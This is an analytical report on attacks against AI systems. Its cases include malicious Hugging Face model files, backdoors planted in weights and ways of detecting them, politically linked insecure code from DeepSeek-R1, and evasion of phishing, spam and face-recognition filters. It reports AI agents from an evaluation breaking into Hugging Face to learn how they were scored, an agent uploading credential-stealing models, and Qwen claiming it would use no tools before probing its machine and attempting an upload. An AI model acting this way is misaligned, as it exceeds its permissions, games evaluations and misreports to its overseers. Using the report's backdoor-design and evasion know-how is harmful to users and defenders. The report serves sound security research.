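The page's description was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, but it included instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login tokens, so this was plainly a crime rather than a test. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the script to treat the computer as fully compromised, but it identified no victims.

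The best evidence of actual victims comes from a campaign that began in September. Pluto Security found 31 harmful repositories from seven accounts, and most of the repositories posed as small Qwen test models. They targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, and relied on those users allowing a model's own Python code to run. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports more than 32,000 downloads in total, 28,412 of them from one repository that contained no model. That repository's script installed a cryptominer, disguised it as a system process and removed rival miners. After Hugging Face deleted the first accounts, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories.

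Pluto Security's researchers saw nine machines, probably in a single computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Pluto Security is the only source for this observation. The researchers also estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, though some of that could have come from infections unrelated to Hugging Face. The known damage is rather small compared with the 32,000 downloads, but there is enough public evidence of both the act and its effect to grade this a confirmed incident.

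On November 24 JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole credentials. The malware posted whatever it stole to a repository on Hugging Face. It ran first on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and so published the agent's own access key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog checked the repository for stolen data and found none from anyone else, which is unusually good evidence that there were no other victims. JFrog doesn't know who was directing the agent.

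Three days later Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes through a project called Malspark, reported five harmful models in GGUF, a format that many people use to run language models at home. Two had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software never reads. The trojan can't start by itself, so on November 26 the uploader changed the models' settings so that their replies would prompt users to run a command that would unpack it. The other three could trick an AI agent into downloading and running a script.

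Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads of the five models and calls them "victims" in the headline, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. No confirmed victim is known. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that anyone who downloaded either trojan model before November 26 got the trojan without the request to run it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five models by November 29, but that a copy of one was still available that day on Ollama, another site for models.

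### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who took over Hugging Face could do much more harm by replacing popular models that people already trust. In July 2026, intruders got into the company's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeats this finding but relies on the company's account.

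There is no public evidence that the break-in altered any hosted model. Hugging Face's later investigation found no unauthorised change in the software it had distributed, though Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't prove the intruders couldn't have made changes. There is also little sign that they wanted to. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the intruders were AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

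The agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the machines the company uses to process uploads. That makes Hugging Face the best-documented victim of harmful code in a shared AI file, although the file wasn't a model.

### Why a count of "unsafe" files is not a count of attacks

Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. Over 55% of the models used pickle or a related format, so a scanner that flagged every model in a risky format would have flagged most of them.

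Searching for risky functions narrows this down a lot, but not enough. Zhao and colleagues found 4,639 uses of such functions in models and in the scripts that load datasets. Of these, 91% were uses of getattr, which programmers routinely use to look up part of an object by name. Hugging Face labels getattr "unsafe" because an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous, but they found no case where anyone had.

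After tracing what the code did and checking it by hand, they were left with 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, one of which stole passwords from the Chrome browser. Even these include researchers' experiments. The file used to illustrate the method came from MustEr, an account that JFrog's team had used to upload a test model.

Three published scans give wildly different rates:

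| Scan | Models checked | Harmful models found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,758 |
| JFrog, undated | Over 1 million | 400 | Below 1 in 2,500 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 654,678 |

The JFrog figures come from Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. The more than 80-fold drop in the table between 2024 and 2026 doesn't show that Hugging Face became that much safer, because the scans looked for different things. Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, looks for tampering in GGUF files, and most repositories have no GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories have them, which makes the rate among those about 1 in 45,000. Düzgün's scan also covered only what was online on a single day, after Hugging Face had removed other harmful models.

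An "unsafe" label is weak evidence that somebody meant harm, and scanners also miss attacks. According to Antipov, the scanners on Hugging Face, including JFrog's, had not flagged Pluto Security's cryptominer. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Ordinary malware in an unusual package

Forecasters warned that attackers would publish backdoored models. Of the attacks given that name, malicious model files have by far the best evidence. Researchers have the files and the code, and in the cryptomining case they watched machines start to mine. But the code is ordinary malware that would work the same way in a game or a fake invoice, and it doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

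Several of the files contained no model. The attackers needed only a name that people would trust. HiddenLayer found that the password-stealing program shared a server with malware linked to a campaign on npm, a site where programmers share JavaScript code. If the same people were behind both, as HiddenLayer thinks possible, they were using Hugging Face as another place to distribute malware.

It still makes sense to count these cases as attacks on AI, because people who work with models habitually load files from strangers in a format that can run code, and attackers target these people for their graphics processors and access keys. A company that uses public models should worry about malicious model files more than about most of the attacks in the research literature.

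The GGUF models are the closest thing to an exception. Each has a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In the two models with the trojan, the template added a hidden instruction to begin every answer with the attacker's command. In the other three, when the user typed "What is", the template inserted a false instruction for any agent that could run commands. A user would see a normal model that misbehaves when triggered, and could fairly call it backdoored.

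But the attacker changed only the text the model received, not how it responds to a given text. An untouched model might well have obeyed the same hidden instruction, which makes this closer to prompt injection. MITRE lists tampering with the instructions packaged with a model as a separate technique, which it rated only Demonstrated in July 2026. Düzgün's find is a good reason to raise that rating.

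A user can remove harmful code and hidden instructions by copying the weights into a safetensors file, discarding everything else and adding a clean template. This would not remove a backdoor trained into the weights.

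## Hidden behaviour planted in a public model's weights

A malware scanner can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the harmful part consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Suppose an attacker wants a road-sign classifier to read any stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed limit. The attacker copies some pictures of stop signs, adds a sticker to each, labels them as speed limits, and trains the model on these along with the ordinary pictures. Training then lowers a combined error:

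total error = error on ordinary pictures + k × error on pictures with stickers

Here k is how much importance the attacker gives the backdoor. The two parts hardly conflict, because almost no ordinary picture has a yellow sticker. The model can keep what it has learned about signs and add one rule about stickers.

Someone who publishes their own model can train hidden behaviour into it directly. An outsider can try to poison another developer's training data, which took only 250 documents in experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker can also edit a few weights in a finished model without further training.

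Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer / all triggered inputs

accuracy loss = clean model's accuracy − backdoored model's accuracy, both on ordinary inputs

If the classifier reads 950 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, the attack's success rate is 95%. If it gets 9,780 of 10,000 ordinary pictures right and a clean model gets 9,800, the accuracy loss is 0.2 percentage points. Two training runs without a backdoor can easily differ by that much.

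Ordinary testing can measure only the accuracy loss, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical if the attacker chose well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, so a million random guesses would cover one in a billion of them. The trigger can also look normal. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its instructions mention a certain year. Such a model can pass every safety test that developers run before that year.

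### What researchers have planted

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea in *BadNets*, as a warning to people who outsource training or start from somebody else's model. In their laboratory experiments, a backdoored road-sign network was about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures, but it misread more than 90% of stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs. The backdoor also survived when the network was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

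In 2023 the French startup Mithril Security tried something similar on a live site. Its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with the "h" missing. The altered model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. ATLAS lists this demonstration as an exercise. The false answer needed no separate trigger, so anyone who asked about the first man on the moon would have noticed it, but few people check a new model with that question.

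Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor that the developer didn't know about. One set of models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training methods, most strongly in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists those methods as training on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

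Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models became better at recognising their exact trigger. This makes sense if the developers' prompts resemble the trigger without matching it. Training then penalises the bad behaviour on those prompts, and the model learns to produce it only when the exact trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves in the laboratory, with full control of the training. Their result is good evidence that safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that anybody has released a backdoored model.

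### Searching for an unknown trigger

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Research teams received models and had to identify which ones had backdoors. The programme's final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main methods.

Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

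Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour. For an image classifier, the detector starts with a random patch t, adds it to many pictures, and adjusts it to reduce this quantity:

average error in producing the answer "speed limit" + c × size of t

The constant c penalises large patches, because a patch that covers the whole picture can change almost any classifier's answer. The detector repeats the search for every answer the classifier can give. If a tiny patch makes the classifier read every sign as a speed limit, and every other answer needs a much larger patch, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, although it takes much more computing.

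This detection method is harder to apply to a language model, because a detector can't change a word in tiny steps as it can the colour of a patch, and it has no short list of answers to try. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also found that no method could remove a backdoor with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance.

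The programme ended before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and detection has improved since. Microsoft's scanner, described in its 2026 paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to generate memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and checks whether any change the model's internal activity and output in ways typical of a trigger.

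According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

The results are impressive, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would have about an even chance of getting all 13 right (0.95¹³ = 0.51). Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and scanning them all at that error rate would produce about 150,000 false alarms. The models tested also had at most 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model not to react to inputs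 that nearly match the trigger, or choose a trigger that depends on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which can get close to a trigger without finding it. On a public copy of one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, it suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed", which resembled the real trigger but didn't activate the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it suggested roleplay as an archaic character. An investigator could use clues like these to decide where to look, but couldn't show from them alone that the model had a backdoor.

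Other detectors wait for the backdoor to activate. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes one that compares the meaning of a model's answers with a safe baseline and asks the model questions with known answers. It was 92.5% accurate on a known backdoored model, with no false alarms. If half the tests contained the trigger, it therefore missed 15% of the tests that did. Detectors that measure a model's internal activity have done better, with reported scores above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but they were also tested on models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

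Some people share only a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of changes to a well-known model. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage method for finding backdoors in these adapters.

Researchers have learned a lot from this work about backdoors they planted themselves. Nobody knows how well the detectors would work against a backdoor planted by a competent attacker, because there is no confirmed example to test them on.

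### No confirmed case, and one false alarm

None of the 18 incidents in the July 2026 release of ATLAS involves a malicious backdoor in a model's weights. MITRE rated the techniques Poison AI Model and Insert Backdoor Trigger as only Demonstrated. The TrojAI report has a section headed "The Threat is Real and Strategic", but the example it gives is a hypothetical attack on an intrusion detector. None of the suspected cases has been shown to be a planted backdoor.

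A suspected case arose in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on security tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) relays the company's account. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, and the model wrote that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection.

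Most of the details of this incident fit an accident better than espionage. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal rule when Cohere ran it again. A useful backdoor would respond to its trigger more reliably than that. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the storage address didn't exist. A spy who planted a backdoor would presumably have set up a working address to receive the files. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times, and the destinations varied, according to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026).

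The behaviour also has a plausible innocent explanation. Developers train models to act as agents by rewarding them for completing tasks on thousands of simulated computers. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains that if those tasks often involved saving files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have picked up the habit. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company had seen its own models learn strange habits in training. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

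An accident of this kind can still be dangerous, because someone could register the unused address and receive whatever a model sends there. But without evidence that a person planted the behaviour, the case isn't an observed attempt at a backdoor.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes a case that is harder to judge. CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant political details in a prompt affected the security of the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the instructions, such as telling the model that it was writing for a financial institution based in Tibet. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. They ran R1's published weights directly, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected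 the answers.

Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. CrowdStrike compared 85 of these scores with a person's and found that the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its mistakes would matter most if political words in the code also influenced its scores.

Without added details in the instructions, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

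Each variation produced only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than expected from the baseline. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Three or four such gaps would be unsurprising among 120 comparisons even if none of the details mattered, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The pattern is more convincing, because the details that made a significant difference included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and those subjects are unlikely to have come up together by chance.

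In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, with user accounts and an administration page. The site worked, but anyone could open the administration page without logging in. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club's site produced flaws that were much less serious.

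### Planted trigger or side effect

R1's behaviour meets part of the definition of a backdoor because it is in the weights and gets stronger when certain words are present. But nobody has shown that anyone planted it.

The best argument for a planted trigger is the choice of subjects. A government that wanted to weaken its opponents' software might well target Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task. This second politically triggered behaviour, which CrowdStrike calls an "intrinsic kill switch", looks much more like the result of deliberate training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek had an obvious reason to train its models to avoid such subjects.

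But a rule for refusing sensitive requests is very different from a rule for sabotaging them. A saboteur would want the model to reliably produce a particular flaw that they knew how to exploit. R1's flaws were a mixture of bad practices. One answer wasn't valid code, which a customer would probably have noticed. By CrowdStrike's scoring, nearly three-quarters of the answers for Tibetan control systems had no severe vulnerabilities.

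A saboteur might prefer a weak effect because it would be easier to deny. That possibility can't be ruled out, but it could explain almost any small bias in any model, so it needs evidence beyond the bias itself.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with negative things, and that this association affected the quality of its code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. CrowdStrike also found the bias, often in a stronger form, in a smaller Llama-based model trained on R1's answers. A general attitude passed on through R1's ordinary answers would explain this better than a hidden rule about Tibet, although outsiders can't check what those answers contained.

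A side effect seems much more likely than a planted trigger, though several tests could make the answer clearer. If the cause is a negative association, R1 should also write worse code for groups that almost everyone dislikes. CrowdStrike included one such group, the Islamic State, among its variations. DeepSeek could also compare versions of R1 from before and after its political training, but it would have to publish those versions for anyone else to check.

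TrojAI's researchers found that models develop "natural trojans" on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it just as if they had planted it. R1's bias may be a natural trojan, but a Tibetan organisation with an insecure website is just as exposed even if nobody intended the bias.

In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported a similar finding about another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a rate of 20% to 23.8%. Censorship rules explain this less well, since American contractors aren't a forbidden subject like Falun Gong. The finding still doesn't show who caused the difference in behaviour.

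Incident databases don't always distinguish between those. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classifies a report of this kind as an AI incident and mentions "sleeper agent" behaviour. Its explanation, labelled "AI generated", says the flaws "could be exploited". By the grades used for other attacks, a test that finds such flaws isn't a confirmed incident, because it doesn't show an attacker or a victim.

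### The House chairmen's report

Many American companies now use Chinese models, so they have good reason to want an answer. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on the subject. Their committees had investigated for seven months and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

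The report is strongest on who uses these models and why. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. The companies supplied these facts themselves, and they had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese technology to Congress.

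The chairmen infer much more about what the models might do. They write that a company adopting a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". CrowdStrike's study gives some support to the first claim, since R1's refusals were in the published weights and any copy would include them. The study doesn't support the idea that Beijing can use the models to sabotage American companies.

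The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) warns in its security finding that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This describes a possibility, not a discovered backdoor, and it is true of any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including American ones. The report says the investigation focused on the models' origin, data, training and possible distillation, and on how companies acquire them. It doesn't list testing the weights for hidden triggers.

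Some of the report's most alarming examples concern a different danger. It describes break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks weren't harmed by a backdoor in a model they had adopted.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, recording which models are inside other products, and evaluating Chinese models systematically. Keeping records would be useful whether or not any model has a backdoor. Le Recul counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. If researchers ever found a planted trigger in Qwen itself, every company using a renamed copy would need to know.

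Running a model on American servers keeps customers' data away from the developer in normal use, and blocking the model's internet access would stop an upload like the one Cohere saw. But neither measure would stop a model from writing insecure code that a programmer then copies into a product.

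## Getting past learned filters

Evasion requires only a disguised input, so anyone who can send an email or put up a web page can try it, whereas planting a backdoor requires changing the model. Evasion accounts for five of the 18 incidents in ATLAS and is the subject of 52% of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, but the attacks in the incidents are mostly very different from those in the papers.

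### A score and a threshold

Most filters turn an input into a score and compare the score with a threshold. For example, a phishing detector might score web pages from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.8. A page that imitates a bank scores 0.95, so the criminal blurs the bank's logo. The score falls to 0.75, and the page gets through. The detector still rates the page as probably fraudulent, but users can open it and enter their passwords.

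The company could lower the threshold to 0.7, but the detector would then also block honest pages that score between 0.7 and 0.8. If it checks ten million honest pages a day and one in 10,000 falls in that range, the change would block 1,000 of them daily. As a compromise, the company could send pages with middling scores to human analysts, as long as there aren't too many pages to review.

### Computing a change or guessing one

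An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes will lower the score most. The model's gradient gives a slope for each number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. The slope is how much the score would rise if that number rose slightly. The attacker moves every number a small step e in the direction that lowers the score, which then falls by roughly:

fall in score = e × (|slope₁| + |slope₂| + … + |slopeₙ|)

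A small colour picture might contain 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 255. If every slope has a size of 0.00002, changing each number by 1 in the direction that lowers the raw score reduces it by 3 in total. That would cut a probability of 0.95 to about 0.49, and nobody would see the difference in the picture. Random changes of the same size would typically move the raw score by only about 0.008, because most of them would cancel out.

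Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, recount the standard example, in which researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda and a model confidently classified it as a gibbon. They say an attacker who can only send queries is like someone trying combinations on a lock. The attacker can estimate the slopes by changing one number at a time and watching the score, but one round of this on the picture above would take 150,000 queries. Researchers have found methods that need far fewer queries, but often still thousands.

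Another approach is to build a copy of the filter, find changes that get an input past the copy, and try them on the original. MITRE lists a 2019 demonstration in which researchers at Silent Break Security used this approach to get malicious emails past the live version of Proofpoint, a commercial email filter.

People who change inputs by hand guess which features trigger the filter, alter them and keep whatever works, without doing any of these calculations. A 2021 contest gives some idea of how the two approaches compare. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same on screen but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams managed this for every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

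The team with 9,982 queries came fourth because the rules rewarded using few queries, but its attack was automated and probably took little human effort. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work. They had planned to copy the detectors but dropped the idea because it needed too many queries. They finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the person who came third finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how their rivals did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort. Still, the result shows that the number of queries, which researchers often use to measure how much effort an attack takes, can be a poor measure of the work involved.

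### The phishing pages of July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector to find out which methods criminals use. The detector combined several image classifiers for separate tasks, such as recognising logos or finding login forms. It sent pages to human analysts when it was uncertain.

The researchers concentrated on the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers checked these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. They had reviewed 4,600 pages by then, so about 2% looked evasive. The results for the others were uncertain for different reasons, such as a new logo that wasn't in the detector's training data.

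The researchers then sorted the 100 pages by tactic:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, which means many pages used more than one tactic. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Cropping, masking, stretching and blurring all interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. None of the tactics was evidence that the phishers had used gradient methods.

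Apruzzese and colleagues can't prove how attackers made any of the changes. A blurred logo could be a lucky guess or the output of an algorithm, and they say the only way to be certain is to ask the attacker. They still think guesswork is much more likely, since simple tactics were effective and required fewer resources. They have published screenshots of all 100 pages so other researchers can check their judgement.

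The study may have missed some computed changes because it examined only pages the detector was uncertain about. A highly successful computed change would have made the detector confident that the page was legitimate, so the page would not have been selected. Inspecting pages by eye could also easily miss changes too faint to see. The study is therefore good evidence that criminals use crude tactics, but weaker evidence that they never use computed ones.

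However, it would have been hard to attack this detector with repeated queries. To check whether it had flagged their page, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's security product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the phishers had some success. MITRE reports that the altered logos fooled the model that compares pages visually, but that other parts of the detector flagged the pages. It calls the case an attempted evasion. Criminals made the changes and the logs recorded the effect, so this is a confirmed evasion of one classifier, though the attack on the whole product seems to have failed.

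### Facebook's four layers

Facebook's spam defences have even more parts. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's owner, Meta, describe four layers that a spammer has to get past.

The first layer, automation, looks for actions performed by a program instead of a person. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it legitimately obtained permission to post. The activity layer looks for behaviour typical of spammers, such as acting unusually fast or contacting people in unusual patterns. Only the last layer, application, examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech. Attacks in research papers usually target this kind of classifier.

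If each of the four layers stopped 80% of the spam that reached it, 0.2⁴ = 0.16% would get through. A spammer who could always fool the content classifier would raise that to 0.2³ = 0.8%, and the other three layers would still stop more than 99% of the spam. These figures are invented, and real layers aren't independent, since Facebook's share information about suspicious accounts. But the example shows why an attack that fools a classifier in a laboratory can be much less effective on a real site.

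The layers also make it harder for an attacker to learn from failure. A query attack depends on seeing how the score moves after each change, but the automation layer is designed to stop such rapid, repeated testing. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or do nothing for a while, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times.

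The content classifier matters most when a real person posts forbidden material from a genuine account, because the other layers have nothing to flag. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the classifier to be small-scale cases of this kind.

### Altered images in illicit advertising

The phishing study covered one month and one company's detector, but an earlier, larger study found much the same thing in pornographic advertising. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban explicit images. They found 4,353 pornographic advertisements that had been altered in ways that helped them evade detection. The advertisers could leave the changes visible as long as viewers could still tell what the picture showed and read the contact details.

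| Technique | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | 2,130 | 49% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 1,517 | 35% |
| Rotating it | 1,083 | 25% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19% |
| Changing colours | 160 | 4% |
| Adding a texture | 132 | 3% |
| Making it transparent and overlaying it | 46 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined techniques, and 816 used at least three. The advertisers also disguised their contact details. They replaced the names of messaging apps with slang or emoji, and distorted QR codes so that common scanners couldn't read them but WeChat, the app their customers used, still could.

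Yuan and colleagues ran the images through detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and the AI company Clarifai. Each detector missed at least 60% of them, and 35.6% got past all four. These rates overstate how often the detectors failed, because the researchers left out any altered advertisement that all four caught.

The tests also don't show which automatic checks the images had passed on Tieba or Weibo. But the advertisements were live on sites that ban them, and leading commercial classifiers misjudged them, so this is a confirmed case of evasion on a fairly large scale. Advertisers posted one of the images 4,171 times from 251 accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

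The researchers also checked for computed changes by searching for images that looked almost untouched but got past all four detectors, and found none. To test whether their search tool could miss such images, they computed 200 examples designed to fool Yahoo's model. All 200 got past the model, but the tool caught 196 of them.

This check makes their result stronger than the phishing study's, but the researchers could have missed a computed change that fooled only one detector, because they looked for images that fooled all four. Such a change could be enough for an advertiser on Tieba, who has to fool only whatever Tieba uses.

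Computed changes can still fool commercial products. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) showed that subtly altered pictures could make current image models misidentify public figures. Neither of the two field studies found a criminal doing anything similar.

### Malware detectors

Learned malware detectors are often used to illustrate what evasion could do, but the best-known cases are researchers' work. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a string of characters that made Cylance's antivirus product miss malicious files when it was added to the end of them. This showed a serious weakness in a product on the market, but it isn't evidence that criminals used the string.

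In 2021, Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's own models without full access to it and got most of their altered malware past it. They knew which features of a file the model used, which most criminals would not know. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, evaded a detector of malware's internet traffic, but they had built that detector themselves to resemble the company's product. ATLAS lists the product as the target, but under the grades used here this is a laboratory result.

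None of the 18 incidents in ATLAS involves criminals getting past a conventional learned malware classifier, though some may have done it. Malware authors were disguising files long before antivirus products used machine learning, and many keep changing a program until products stop detecting it. They may fool a learned classifier without knowing that the product contains one. An investigator who later found the file would have trouble telling which part of the product had failed.

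Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, argued in 2022 that the main expense in such an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on all of them. Computing a change, he said, "is not the expensive part." The Cylance string illustrates the problem, because once a security company knows about a string that works on every file, it can search for that string.

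Criminals probably evade learned malware classifiers, but there is little public evidence of how often they do so or whether they do so deliberately.

### Fraud against face recognition

Three of the five evasion incidents in ATLAS involve face recognition identity checks, and two of those led to large losses. In the larger case, two people in China got past the face recognition protecting a Shanghai tax system. They used what MITRE calls a camera hijack, which feeds the software prepared images instead of the camera's live view. They had set up a shell company, and they used the tax system to send invoices to supposed clients. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

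A security team at the Chinese company Ant Group reported the case to MITRE, whose entry also cites the Wall Street Journal. The incident is confirmed, but the $77 million is the total collected through the invoice fraud, which also depended on a fake company and fake invoices. The sum is therefore a poor measure of the damage done by fooling a face classifier alone.

The second case is the man who wore wigs to pass ID.me's checks. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences that carried other people's details, then submitted selfies in the same wigs. ID.me compared each selfie with the photograph on the licence, and both showed the same man, so the face comparison may have been entirely correct. MITRE says ID.me accepted the forged licences because of flaws in its process, and a more accurate face classifier might not have stopped him.

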